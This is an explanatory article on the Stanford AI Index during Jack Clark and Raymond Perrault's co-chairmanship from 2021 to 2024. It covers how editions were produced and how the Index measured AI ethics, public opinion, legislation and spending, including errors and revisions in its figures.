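# The AI Index under Jack Clark and Raymond Perrault, 2021 to 2024

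## What the AI Index is and how the co-chairs ran it

The AI Index is an annual statistical report on artificial intelligence (AI), and also the name of the small team at Stanford University that produces it. Each edition gathers figures on research papers, the test scores of AI systems, investment, jobs, education and legislation, most of them for the year before publication. The team is part of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI) but calls itself an independent initiative there. A steering committee of academics and company people oversees it. Raymond Perrault and Jack Clark headed that committee for the 2021 to 2024 editions. Perrault was a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International. Clark was a former journalist who had just left the AI company OpenAI and went on to co-found Anthropic, another AI company. The editions list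 them as "co-directors", while Clark and Stanford HAI also use "co-chair" for the same post.

### Origin and mission

The Index began as an offshoot of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, a Stanford project in which panels of scholars will review the field periodically for a century. Eric Horvitz, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and Mary Horvitz endowed AI100, which published its first report in the autumn of 2016. In Stanford News' launch story, *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*, AI100's faculty director, Russ Altman, explained that the study wanted more continuous measurements to supplement these widely spaced reviews. Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford, conceived the Index and assembled its committee, which included Perrault, Clark and the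 economist Erik Brynjolfsson, then at MIT, from the start. The committee hired one project manager and published the first edition in 2017. Shoham conceded at the time that it was still very centred on the United States.

The AI Index's stated purpose was modest at first. In 2017, MIT IDE, the university's research group on the digital economy, described that purpose as an informed conversation about AI "that is grounded in data". *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018) used nearly the same words. *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019) went further, promising "unbiased, rigorously-vetted data" to policymakers, researchers, executives, journalists and the general public. Clark and Perrault sat on the committee that made this promise and inherited it when they became co-chairs.

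The Index's statement of its aims expanded under Clark and Perrault. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) added that the data would be "globally sourced" and that the report aimed to be the world's most credible and authoritative source on AI. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) changed "globally" to "broadly". The introduction to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) presents the aim as achieved, describing the Index as recognised around the world as one of the most credible sources. Stanford HAI (2026) still used both phrases in January 2026.

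None of these introductions defines "unbiased". The closest to a definition is Shoham's statement to VentureBeat (2019) that the team had set out to be "religious about the quality and objectivity of the data". As an example, he said the team had refused to rank countries because combining unlike measures into one score distorts them. Instead, it had built the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, a website where readers choose which indicators matter to them. On this view, objectivity mostly means being cautious about combining measures. That leaves open who decides what to measure, a question that from 2021 concerned the committee Perrault and Clark led.

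### The two co-chairs, and when they took over

Perrault came to the job after a long career in AI research. According to SRI's *C. Raymond Perrault*, he taught until 1983 at the University of Toronto, where he and his students were the first to apply speech act theory to computer processing of conversation. The theory treats an utterance as an action, such as a request or a promise, which a listener has to recognise. He then moved to SRI and ran its Artificial Intelligence Center from 1988 to 2017. He also helped lead CALO, a project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA to build an office assistant that learns from its user. Stanford HAI's *Ray Perrault* lists Siri among the technologies that came out of it. He had been president of the main international societies for AI and for computational linguistics, and had co-edited the journal *Artificial Intelligence* for a decade.

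According to CSET, a Georgetown University think tank where he was a fellow, Clark had worked as a journalist, covering neural networks for Bloomberg and distributed computing for The Register. He then became policy director of OpenAI, and he writes Import AI, a weekly newsletter on AI research. A biography published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2018) already described him as helping to run the Index. In an interview with Maguire (2020), in *The Artificial Intelligence Index*, he said he was motivated by an "almost naive belief" that giving policymakers better data would help societies cope with the disruption AI might cause to work. He said the Index had less employment data than he wanted because governments did not collect the figures.

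Stanford HAI's current staff page, *People of AI Index*, lists Clark as a founding member in 2017 and co-chair from 2019 to 2024, but the 2019 start doesn't fit the publications. In the December 2019 edition, Perrault and colleagues named Shoham as chair, Perrault as "report coordinator" and Clark as an ordinary member from OpenAI. On 7 January 2020, Maguire still introduced Clark as a committee member. The first sign of the change came on 4 January 2021, when Clark (2021) wrote in *Import AI 230* that he had left OpenAI and would soon announce the new report of "a project I co-chair".

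Two months later, the March 2021 edition became the first to name the pair. Publication had moved from December to the following spring, where it stayed, so no edition is dated 2020 and fifteen months separate Shoham's last edition as chair from their first. Perhaps the committee agreed on the handover at the very end of 2019, and the staff page dates the term from then. Counted by the editions they were responsible for, their term runs from 2021 to 2024.

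### Before the first joint edition

In October 2019 the Index brought more than 150 specialists to Stanford for a day to discuss how to measure AI. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020), which helped shape the Index's later work, summarized the discussion as six unsolved problems. There was no agreed definition of AI, and the choice of definition changes every later count of papers, investment or jobs. Researchers tracked technical progress by scores on benchmarks (fixed tests on which AI systems can be compared), but dropped the easy ones as systems mastered them, which breaks the long data series an index needs. The remaining problems concerned the data on publications, the economic effects of AI, its effects on society, and the risks of systems already in use. The paper's section on these risks consists mostly of questions.

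The other was a survey of readers. In 2020 the team asked more than 140 people in government, industry and academia what they found useful in the report and what it should change. Zhang, Mishra and colleagues reported three main requests and what they did about each:

- Readers wanted better coverage of technical performance. The team enlarged that chapter and did more of the analysis itself.
- They wanted more data on diversity and ethics. The team collected more, and found that in several areas the AI community had no good information to collect.
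- They wanted to compare countries. The team added national figures on economics and publications, along with a summary of the AI strategies that different governments had adopted.

The second request was the least successful. The chapter on diversity ran to sixteen pages and the one on ethics to only ten. In its announcement of the edition, *The 2021 AI Index* (2021), Stanford HAI admitted that progress in AI ethics was hard to quantify, that figures on diversity were scarce, and that most data on government spending were inconsistent and often untrustworthy. Clark concluded from this, in the same announcement, that governments should spend more on gathering data about AI. This was mild advocacy, and it followed directly from what he had told Maguire a year earlier.

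### How an edition came together

The credits in the four editions, read with a couple of Stanford job advertisements, show the order of work fairly well.

The steering committee set the scope of the Index. Besides the co-chairs, it had nine members in 2021, seven in 2022, and nine in both 2023 and 2024. It shared the planning with a program manager. When Stanford HAI advertised that job, it made the manager responsible for the strategic plans, the timetable and the delivery of the annual report, "working closely with the AI Index Steering Committee". The manager was also to find outside money.

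Data partners, the outside organisations that supply figures, came next. Stanford HAI thanked eighteen of them in the 2024 edition, up from ten in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022). Six appear in all four editions:

- LinkedIn;
- the consultancy McKinsey;
- the investment tracker Quid;
- the Computing Research Association, which surveys North American doctoral programmes;
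- the network Women in Machine Learning;
- a firm that analyses job advertisements and went by the names Burning Glass, Emsi Burning Glass and Lightcast in turn.

Using the same data suppliers each year makes the AI Index's figures comparable from one year to the next. It also means the Index adopts each supplier's definition of an "AI job" or an "AI company". Mishra and colleagues had put this problem of definition at the top of their list.

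The team also gathered its own data, and this part of the project grew most visibly. For 2021 it surveyed leading universities about their AI courses. For 2022 it polled robotics researchers on what they paid for robotic arms and searched the legislative records of 25 countries for laws mentioning AI. A year later the search covered 127 countries. Students did much of this work. In *HAI Research Assistant Opportunities*, Stanford HAI sought students to help with the report, its databases of AI laws and regulations, and the Vibrancy Tool. The 2023 edition lists eight undergraduate researchers, and the 2024 edition lists eleven.

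A research manager, who was also editor in chief, compiled the material into each year's report. Daniel Zhang held the job in 2021 and 2022, and Nestor Maslej, Zhang's research associate on the 2022 edition, held it in 2023 and 2024. In 2024 the team disclosed that it had used ChatGPT and Claude to tighten and copy-edit drafts that people had written.

The co-chairs' letter came last. The 2021 edition opens with an unsigned introduction, and the first letter signed by Clark and Perrault is in the 2022 edition. The two men use these letters to interpret the figures. In 2022 they argued that ethical problems were growing partly because companies were putting AI into wide use, and partly because larger and more capable systems also had more potential to do harm. The same letter contains a small error, although the report promises rigorous vetting. It gives private investment in AI in 2021 as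 $96.5 billion, "103%" more than the $46 billion of 2020, but the list of main findings on the next page gives $93.5 billion. A rise of 103% from $46 billion comes to about $93.4 billion, so the figure in the letter is almost certainly a misprint.

After publishing an edition, the team put the data behind its charts online for anyone to download. To promote the 2021 edition, Stanford HAI held two public events and five online briefings for policymakers and industry leaders, according to its *2020–2021 Annual Report* (2022).

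From 2022, Stanford HAI listed contributors by chapter, which gives a rough indication of how much of the work the co-chairs did themselves. It credited Clark on all five chapters of the 2022 edition and Perrault on four. In 2023 both were credited on all eight. In 2024 Perrault was credited on all nine, and Clark on only two, technical performance and responsible AI. The author order changed in a similar way. Through 2023 the pair were listed last, where senior authors often appear, but in 2024 Perrault moved up to third while Clark stayed at the end. The chapter lists include anyone who gave data, analysis, advice or comments, so a person credited may have spent months editing or had a single conversation. Still, Clark's drop from every chapter to two of nine is hard to attribute to record-keeping, and it suggests that Perrault was doing most of the co-chairs' work by their last joint edition.

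### Where the pages went

The contents pages roughly show what the committee chose to cover. The table gives each chapter's length in pages, counted from its first page to the first page of the next chapter, with its share of all pages before the appendix in brackets. The ethics chapter became "Responsible AI" in 2024.

| Edition | Ethics or responsible AI | Policy | Public opinion | All pages before the appendix |
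|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 10 (6%) | 26 (15%) | no chapter | 176 |
| March 2022 | 39 (20%) | 24 (12%) | no chapter | 195 |
| April 2023 | 43 (13%) | 33 (10%) | 25 (7%) | 343 |
| April 2024 | 54 (12%) | 45 (10%) | 23 (5%) | 457 |

Between 2021 and 2024, the report became more than two and a half times as long. Perrault said in SRI's *The Future of AI*, an interview about the 2024 edition, that the first edition had run to sixty-odd pages. Much of the added space went to the chapters on the economy, which grew from 27 pages to 83, and technical performance, which grew from 39 to 86. Although one of the co-chairs was a policy specialist, the policy chapter gained only nineteen pages, and its share of the text fell from about 15% to 10%.

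The ethics chapter nearly quadrupled in length in 2022, when the team turned from counting papers and news stories about ethics to measuring bias and toxicity in AI systems. Its 20% share of that year's report somewhat overstates its growth, because other parts shrank. The committee dropped the separate chapter on diversity and combined the economy and education, which had taken up 45 pages in 2021, into one 33-page chapter. Both decisions were reversed in 2023. After that, the ethics chapter kept gaining pages, but its share fell to about 12%.

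The AI Index first gave public opinion its own chapter in 2023. The 2019 edition had ten pages headed "Public Perception", but the highlights Perrault and colleagues picked from them were about central banks and legislatures rather than what ordinary people thought. Perrault linked the later interest in such matters to regulation, telling SRI that policymakers who must decide how to regulate AI need measures of whether a system is fair, private and secure.

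## Measuring AI ethics, responsible AI and public opinion

When Perrault and Clark took over, the measures of fairness, privacy and security that Perrault thought regulators needed barely existed. In the 2021 edition, Zhang, Mishra and colleagues mostly measured AI ethics by how much people talked about it, which can increase for years without any AI system becoming fairer. They counted conference papers with ethics-related keywords in their titles and looked at which ethical topics drew the most news coverage. They also said that the field lacked benchmarks.

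### From keywords to test scores

Helen Ngo and Ellie Sakhaee wrote the 2022 chapter, *Technical AI Ethics*. Ngo was a research engineer at Cohere, which builds language models, and Sakhaee was a senior program manager at Microsoft, according to Stanford HAI's announcement of the edition, *The 2022 AI Index* (2022). Ngo and Sakhaee (2022) still counted papers, but they filled most of the chapter with scores from tests that other researchers had run on AI systems. Some of these tests measure how often a model prefers a stereotype about a group of people, or how often a translation system gives a doctor or nurse the wrong gender.

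Ngo and Sakhaee distinguished benchmarks from "diagnostic metrics", which compare how well a system performs a task for different groups of people. Diagnostic metrics come closer to measuring real harm, but developers mostly use them in private, so the chapter relies on benchmarks. Ngo and Sakhaee warned that a benchmark may miss bias that appears only after a model becomes part of a product. They cited research that found no reliable correlation between bias in word embeddings (the numerical representations of words inside language models) and bias in the applications built on those embeddings.

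The chapter was also narrow. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute wrote in its summary that the chapter covered a small part of AI ethics, that work on governance and social norms was going on elsewhere, and that the environmental impact of training large models still had to be assessed. Stanford HAI added a study of environmental impact to the 2023 edition.

### The toxicity finding and its revision

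The first of the chapter's highlights concerned size. A language model with 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, showed "a 29% increase in elicited toxicity" over a model with 117 million. The larger model was Gopher, which Google's AI lab DeepMind had described in December 2021. Researchers elicit and score toxicity like this:

1. They give the model the opening of an English text from a collection called RealToxicityPrompts. Some openings are harmless and some are already toxic.
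2. The model writes a continuation.
3. The Perspective API, a tool from the Google company Jigsaw, estimates the probability that the continuation deserves the label "toxic", meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a conversation.
4. The researchers work out how often the model's continuations are toxic.

The prompt makes a large difference. In Stanford HAI's example, a model will probably continue a sentence about a man walking down the street harmlessly, but is more likely to add something sexist if the man is raging about his girlfriend. The 29% therefore measures how models respond to prompts designed to test them, not how often an ordinary user would encounter abuse. It also appears to be a relative increase, so a rate of 20%, for example, would become about 26%.

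Ngo and Sakhaee called the smaller model the state of the art of 2018. But their chart shows only models from the Gopher family, so they were probably comparing two sizes of one 2021 design. DeepMind trained the whole family on the same data, so the comparison isolates the effect of size fairly well. It doesn't measure what happens when companies train on different data.

Clark told Stanford HAI that bigger and more capable systems were more likely to produce outputs at odds with human values, and that ways of fixing such problems lagged several years behind the systems' capabilities. But larger models in the Gopher family were also much better at recognising toxic comments, so, Clark said, "we can use increasingly large models to police or filter other models".

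The chapter's other evidence was more mixed. In one chart, models trained on unfiltered web text, Wikipedia or e-books had toxicity probabilities of 82% to 90%, while a model trained on web text without the toxic parts had a probability of 8%. The data came from three different papers, but the gap is still much larger than 29%. However, filtering tends to make models less capable, and Ngo and Sakhaee reported that detoxified models got disproportionately worse at African American English, probably because human annotators were more likely to mislabel it as toxic. Larger models did better than smaller ones on Winogender, which tests whether models associate occupations with men or women.

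A year later, Ngo (2023) revised the finding in *Technical AI Ethics*, writing that differences in toxicity can't be attributed to model size alone because toxicity also depends on training data and companies' efforts to reduce harm. The evidence came from HELM, a Stanford project that ran the toxicity test on more than two dozen models from different developers, with between 350 million and 530 billion parameters. Some small models were surprisingly toxic, and models of the same size differed considerably. Ngo couldn't separate the causes because companies closely guarded the details of their training.

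The two results are compatible. Larger models were more toxic in response to provocative prompts within one family trained on the same data, but size was a poor predictor of toxicity across the models that companies offered. Clark's general statement about bigger systems fits the first result much better than the second.

Ngo also reported that instruction-tuning, further training on tasks phrased as instructions, could partly reduce toxicity and bias. Some of the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. In one version of Winogender, instruction-tuned models scored 72% or more, while untuned models with up to 540 billion parameters scored 11% or less. Much of that gap probably reflects how well the models followed the question format, since the largest untuned model, Google's PaLM, scored about 74% on another version of the same test. When models translated into English, instruction-tuning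 made no measurable difference to how often they got "she" wrong.

In the HELM results, models that did better on fairness tests tended to show worse gender bias, and models with less gender bias tended to be more toxic, so no single scale captured a model's ethical quality.

### Which tests developers report

Anka Reuel's chapter, *Responsible AI* (2024), organised the field under four headings: privacy and data governance, transparency and explainability, security and safety, and fairness. It still counted papers and summarised other people's studies, but it also covered the secrecy that had hampered Ngo and included an original analysis of what developers disclose.

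The analysis covered one leading model from each of five developers: OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2, Google's Gemini, Mistral AI's Mistral 7B, and Claude 2 from Anthropic, Clark's company. Reuel checked which developers had published results for these models on five responsible AI benchmarks. TruthfulQA tests whether answers are true, RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen test for toxic text, and BOLD and BBQ test for bias. Three developers reported results on TruthfulQA, no more than two reported results on any other benchmark, and Mistral reported none. The developers overlapped much more in which general ability tests they reported.

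Stanford HAI repeated the comparison in the next two editions. The table shows how many of the possible pairs of model and test had results published by the developers.

| Edition | Models | Responsible AI tests | General ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | 9 of 25 | 35 of 45 |
| 2025 | 7 | 17 of 63 | 34 of 42 |
| 2026 | 7 | 5 of 63 | 36 of 63 |

The gap persisted, but the numbers depend heavily on the choice of tests and models. Reuel's *Responsible AI* (2025) kept only BBQ from the first list and added eight tests, on subjects such as hacking and factual accuracy. Twelve of that year's seventeen results came from two OpenAI models, and OpenAI had created some of the tests. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) used the same nine tests but included only one OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, with a single result. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with more than two results.

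All five developers in the 2024 comparison mentioned internal tests, so an empty cell doesn't mean that a developer did no safety testing. Reuel suggested several reasons for the inconsistency: models may have outgrown the older tests, new tests keep appearing without agreed standards, and developers may publish only favourable results. The comparison can't show which reason matters most. Stanford HAI added in 2026 that some qualities are hard to standardise, since a fairness measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit medical diagnosis.

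That defence doesn't apply to disclosure in general. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a separate project that measures how much developers reveal about their models, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Developers may well test more than they publish, but customers and regulators still can't compare their models.

### Counting incidents

Incident counts look like a more direct measure of harm. In the 2023 edition, Ngo used the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI and other automated systems. It had 260 entries for 2021, 26 times as many as for 2012. Ngo left out 2022 because vetting entries takes a long time.

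At least two changes contributed to the 26-fold rise. More organisations were using AI, which created more opportunities for harm, and people were more aware of the problem and better at recording it. Ngo noted that older incidents were probably underreported. The database dates only from 2019, so its compilers had to reconstruct the earlier years. It includes disputes as well as injuries. One of Ngo's examples is the image generator Midjourney, which critics accused of using artists' work without permission. Without knowing how much AI was in use each year, or what share of incidents reached the database, nobody can work out how much of the rise was additional harm.

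From 2024 the AI Index instead used the AI Incident Database, whose human editors review submissions. Its counts can't be combined with AIAAIC's into a single series, because AIAAIC had 260 cases for 2021 and the AI Incident Database had fewer than 100. Reuel reported 123 incidents for 2023 in the 2024 edition and 233 for 2024 in the 2025 edition. Reuel called the second figure a 56.4% increase, which implies that the total for 2023 had grown from 123 to about 149 as editors added older cases. The count for the newest year in each chart is therefore likely to be too low.

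In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI kept the AI Incident Database as its main source but warned that it favours English-language media and prominent cases. The database recorded 362 incidents for 2025. Stanford HAI also added a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The monitor automatically collects incidents from news in many languages, and logged 435 in January 2026 alone. Both series rise steeply, but they depend largely on the press.

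A survey of companies by the AI Index and McKinsey avoids that dependence, and its results are less dramatic. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident, but among those affected, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%.

### What the public thinks

The 2023 chapter on public opinion reported what ordinary people thought about AI, unlike the "Public Perception" pages of 2019. Stanford HAI listed the chapter among that edition's original data, although all of its surveys came from outside sources.

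The first highlight in Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2023) is that 78% of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, the highest share in any country surveyed, compared with 35% of Americans. The polling company Ipsos interviewed 19,504 adults aged 16 to 74 in 28 countries. The chapter dates the results to 2022, but the interviews took place in late 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

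There are good reasons not to rank countries by such figures. Ipsos runs the survey online, and Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) warned about a different online survey that such samples can overrepresent younger, more urban and more educated people in emerging economies. The Chinese figure probably describes such people better than it describes China's population as a whole. People in different countries may also differ in how readily they agree with any statement. In the 2023 survey, Japan had both the lowest share of people who said they understood AI and the lowest share who said it made them nervous.

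The same chapter included a 2021 survey in which the pollster Gallup and the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation asked 125,911 people in 121 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. East Asia was again the most optimistic region, with 4.4 people expecting help for each one expecting harm. But Northern and Western Europe also ranked among the most optimistic regions, whereas in the Ipsos survey France came last and Germany, Britain and the Netherlands were all below 40%. The contrast between East Asia and the rest therefore looks real, but Western Europe's position depends on the question and the sample. Stanford HAI left out the pollsters' notes on methods "for brevity", so readers of the AI Index had little chance to notice such problems.

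Changes within a country are easier to interpret, since the question and the method mostly stay the same. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2024) reported that 52% of respondents across countries said AI products made them nervous, up 13 percentage points from the previous survey. Ipsos had interviewed 22,816 adults in 31 countries in May and June 2023, about a year and a half after that survey. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia were no longer included, and six other countries had been added, but this made little difference, since nervousness increased in all 24 countries for which Stanford HAI charted the change, by an average of nearly 12 points. Italy had the largest increase, at 24 points, and South Africa the smallest, at one.

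A second pollster, the non-profit Pew Research Center, also found growing concern about AI in its US surveys. The 2023 edition used a Pew survey of 10,260 Americans, 37% of whom were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In Pew's 2023 survey of about 11,000 people, the share was 52%. ChatGPT appeared during this period, but the two pollsters' surveys cannot establish that it caused the increase.

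Worry has since levelled off in the Ipsos surveys, while optimism has grown. According to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2025), the share seeing more benefits than drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2024 in 18 of the 26 countries polled in both years. For the latest edition, Stanford HAI used a survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in March and April 2025. Some 59% saw more benefits than drawbacks, up from 52% in the first survey, and 52% were nervous. Nervousness had risen since 2024, as the highlights report, but only to its 2023 level. The chapter now also covers attitudes to regulation. Only 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, against an average of 54%.

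Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the company's own summary of its next survey, reports that almost equal numbers of people feel excited and nervous about AI, and that often the same people feel both.

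## Counting AI laws, and how governments used the Index

The policy chapter, like the ethics chapter, at first recorded plans and talk. In Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), it was mainly a guide to national AI strategies, in which governments set out how they intend to support AI and spread its benefits. By December 2020, 32 countries and regions had published a strategy, starting with Canada in 2017, and 22 more were preparing one. For the larger countries, the team listed the body in charge, the main aims, any money promised and recent developments. The team left out broader plans for innovation or digital technology, such as Brazil's.

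An official drafting a strategy could learn a good deal from these summaries, some of which were critical. The team remarked, for example, that the American AI Initiative lacked a specific timeline. The chapter's numbers were mostly counts of how often AI was mentioned by members of the American, British and Canadian legislatures and by 16 central banks. The banks' mentions fell from 1,020 in 2019 to 225 in 2020, when they were busy with the pandemic. Governments can publish strategies and legislators can give speeches about AI without changing the law.

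### The keyword search

In 2022 the team dropped the strategies and began counting laws. It searched the websites of 25 national legislatures for "artificial intelligence" in the local language, and counted each law passed since 2016 that had the phrase in its title or text. Stanford HAI reported 18 such laws for 2021, up from one in 2016. Most of the 25 countries were rich, but the sample also included Brazil, China, India, Russia and South Africa.

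The count gives every law the same weight. Russia's 2020 law on AI in Moscow, which set up a five-year experiment and let developers process anonymised personal data, counts as one. So does a British appropriation act of the same year, because one provision let the exams regulator explore the use of AI in marking. Some budget laws are more substantial, such as Canada's 2017 act, which provided C$125 million for the national AI strategy. Stanford HAI's next edition had a similar mixture of examples, including a Kyrgyz law on a park for creative industries and a Spanish law that tells public bodies to minimise bias in their algorithms where technically feasible.

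The search also misses laws that affect AI without naming it. *Artificial intelligence increasing legislation in the US, UK and globally*, a note on the 2022 figures by the British law firm Burges Salmon, gives the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 as an example. A large act with several AI provisions, such as the American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, counts only once. Because the team searched national legislatures, it left out European Union law.

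The search rules varied by country as well. The team meant to count only laws passed by a legislature, but its filter for Britain also let in statutory instruments, which ministers make. For Germany, it searched only laws and ordinances still in force. The Indian and South African websites had no full-text search for laws, so the team used Google. These differences matter because the counts are so small. Spain, Britain and the United States shared first place in 2021 with three laws each.

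### Why the total did not double

The 2023 edition's headline figure was 37 AI laws in 2022, about double the previous year's 18, but much of the increase came from extending the search from 25 countries to 127. According to the country figures in Stanford HAI's chart, only 23 of the 37 laws came from the original 25 countries. The other 14 came from newly added countries, including four from the Philippines and two each from Portugal and Andorra.

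In the original 25 countries, the total rose 28%, from 18 laws to 23. The United States accounted for all of the increase, going from three laws to nine, while the other 24 countries together went from 15 to 14.

The 2023 edition shows its own total for 2021 only as an unlabelled bar in a chart, but the cumulative figures give a rough idea of its size. The team counted 123 laws since 2016, 86 of them passed by the end of 2021, compared with 55 in the previous edition. If the 31 extra laws were spread evenly over 2017 to 2021, the total for 2021 would be about 24, or higher if more of them came in the later years.

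Portugal passed 11 of those earlier laws. Only the United States, with 13, had more, so Portugal would have come second in the 2022 edition if the team had searched its records. Past totals also changed for countries the team had already covered. Italy's count for 2016 to 2021 rose from four to seven, and Britain's fell from five to four. One possible reason for a fall is that the team excludes laws that have since been repealed.

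The set of countries kept changing. It grew to 128 in the 2024 chapter, Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*. The next count covered 116 countries and territories, according to *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2024* (2025), a page on Our World in Data, which republishes statistics with notes on their limits. For 2026 the Index team switched to data on the Group of Twenty large economies from an outside project, Digital Policy Alert. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) adds that the search now includes terms such as "machine learning", and warns that one broad law can matter more than many narrow ones.

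Counts of how often legislators mention AI have the same problem, but here comparing editions makes legislators' interest appear to fall from 2021 to 2022. The 2022 edition reported 1,323 mentions in 25 countries for 2021. The 2024 edition, which searched 80 countries, reported 1,247 for 2022 and 2,175 for 2023.

The trend within one edition is more reliable, since the team applies the same search to every year. Legislatures did write AI into more laws after 2016, but that growth is hard to express as a multiple because the first year has only one law. Stanford HAI cited "18 times more bills" when it announced the 2022 edition, a figure that comes from dividing the 2021 total of 18 by one.

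The Index also uses the counts in its online tool for comparing countries. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), a paper about the tool, lists AI legislation passed as one of the indicators. On that indicator, a country that mentions AI in five minor acts scores higher than one that passes a single comprehensive law.

### American bills and regulations

The American figures were more detailed, but one of them was wrong. According to the highlights of the 2022 policy chapter, state legislators passed one in 50 of the AI bills proposed in 2021, but the chapter's text gives 26 of 131, or one in five. One in 50 was the rate for the federal Congress. An official who read only the highlights would have underestimated the state rate by a factor of ten.

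A year later the number of proposed state bills appeared to fall by more than half, from 131 to 60. Bloomberg Government, a subscription data service, produced the first figure by searching for several terms, including "machine learning" and "algorithmic bias". The team produced the second by searching only for "artificial intelligence".

In the 2023 highlights, Stanford HAI also reported that the share of federal AI bills that became law rose from 2% in 2021 (three of 134) to 10% in 2022 (nine of 88). But both years belonged to the same two-year Congress, and a bill introduced in the first year of a Congress can still pass in the second, so some of the nine may have been introduced in 2021. The share for both years combined was about 5%.

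The 2024 edition gave prominence to a different measure, the rules that US federal agencies issue under existing laws. These regulations are separate from the 37 laws. Stanford HAI counted 25 AI-related regulations in 2023, up from 16 the year before and one in 2016. The number of agencies issuing them rose from 17 to 21. By 2024, most American lawmaking on AI was happening outside Congress. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted 59 federal regulations that year, while the number of AI-related state laws rose from 49 to 131.

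### What officials needed

Perrault and Clark knew about such problems before their first joint edition. Mishra and colleagues recorded six unsolved measurement problems at the October 2019 workshop. The economist Susan Athey said there that governments can't wait ten years to see whether a training scheme raised people's earnings, so they need early measures that predict the later result. She also warned that improving a short-term measure can work against the long-term goal.

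Other sessions dealt with questions closer to an official's daily work. Participants asked whether an "AI company" is one that makes AI tools, one that uses them, or both. Michael Page presented an estimate of American government investment in AI, based on transactions, solicitations and budgets. Several speakers described their projects for tracking national AI policies, and the group noted that few good indicators existed for developing countries.

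Perrault explained why this mattered in Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020), an interview about the workshop. He said that people who want more public money for AI have a reason to choose numbers that show underinvestment, while others may choose numbers that show the government is already spending heavily. He used self-driving cars to illustrate the difficulty, since they depend on AI but AI is a small part of their cost. Clark compared the field to a car industry without horsepower as a standard unit, in which one company advertises its engine's "foxpower" and another its "flypower". He also cautioned against relying on a single score, because a facial recognition system can do well on average and still be very bad at recognising one group.

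An outside critique, Mind Matters' *Stanford's AI Index Report*, had appeared six months earlier, in March 2020. In it, Jeffrey Funk and the economist Gary Smith criticized the 2019 edition, which predates those that Perrault and Clark led. They objected to the claim, made at the Index's launch, that it would track AI as gross domestic product tracks the economy. They called the Index a "well-intentioned hodgepodge" of figures on activity, such as papers published and conference attendance, and compared these figures to the website visits that investors counted instead of profits during the dot-com bubble. They wanted evidence on whether AI made particular industries more productive.

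Much of this was fair, and Perrault agreed with part of it in the September interview. He said that productivity growth was lagging and that someone who can ask a phone more questions isn't necessarily more productive. The criticism also applies to the later counts of laws, which measure how often legislatures write about AI but don't measure the effects.

Figures on activity can also be informative. Funk and Smith doubted that the growth in computing power could continue, and quoted Facebook's head of AI, who thought nobody could afford an experiment costing nine or ten figures. The 2024 edition put the computing cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra at $191 million. In the same edition, Stanford HAI summarised several studies in which AI helped workers do tasks faster and better, which is closer to the evidence Funk and Smith had asked for.

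### Figures that changed after publication

The team tried to meet the need Perrault described, for example by reporting American public spending. The table shows the figures that three successive editions gave for fiscal year 2021.

| Federal AI spending, fiscal year 2021 | 2021 edition | 2022 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian research | $1.5 billion (requested) | $1.53 billion | $1.75 billion |
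| Defence research, by keyword | $5.0 billion (requested) | $9.26 billion | not given |
| Defence research, the department's own count | $0.84 billion | $0.84 billion | $0.84 billion |
| Contracts | not given | $1.79 billion | $2.70 billion |

The civilian figure changed because the government revised it. The gap between the two defence figures is much larger, and it comes from the same problem as Perrault's self-driving car example. Bloomberg Government searched the defence budget for AI keywords and added up the cost of the programmes it found, and the cost of a drone programme could include the drones themselves. The team warned readers about this in both editions. The keyword total nearly doubled between those editions, as the number of matching programmes rose from 305 to 500. The 2022 edition also gives a different total in its appendix, which values the same 500 programmes at $5.9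 billion. In 2023 the team kept only the department's own figure.

For contract spending, the team switched from Bloomberg Government to the data company Govini, whose total also includes grants. Contracts alone made up 62.5% of Govini's total in 2022, almost the same share as in 2021. This puts contracts for 2021 at about $1.7 billion, close to Bloomberg's figure, so most of the apparent increase probably comes from the grants. Spending fell in 2021 according to Bloomberg but rose according to Govini, so an official could have cited the AI Index for either trend.

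The largest revision was to the figure for private investment in 2021. The 2022 economy chapter gives $93.54 billion, which confirms that the $96.5 billion in the co-chairs' letter was an error. A year later, Stanford HAI reported that investment had fallen by 26.7% to $91.9 billion in 2022, the first fall in a decade. That implies a 2021 total of about $125 billion, a third more than the figure published the year before. Using the earlier figure, the fall would have been less than 2%.

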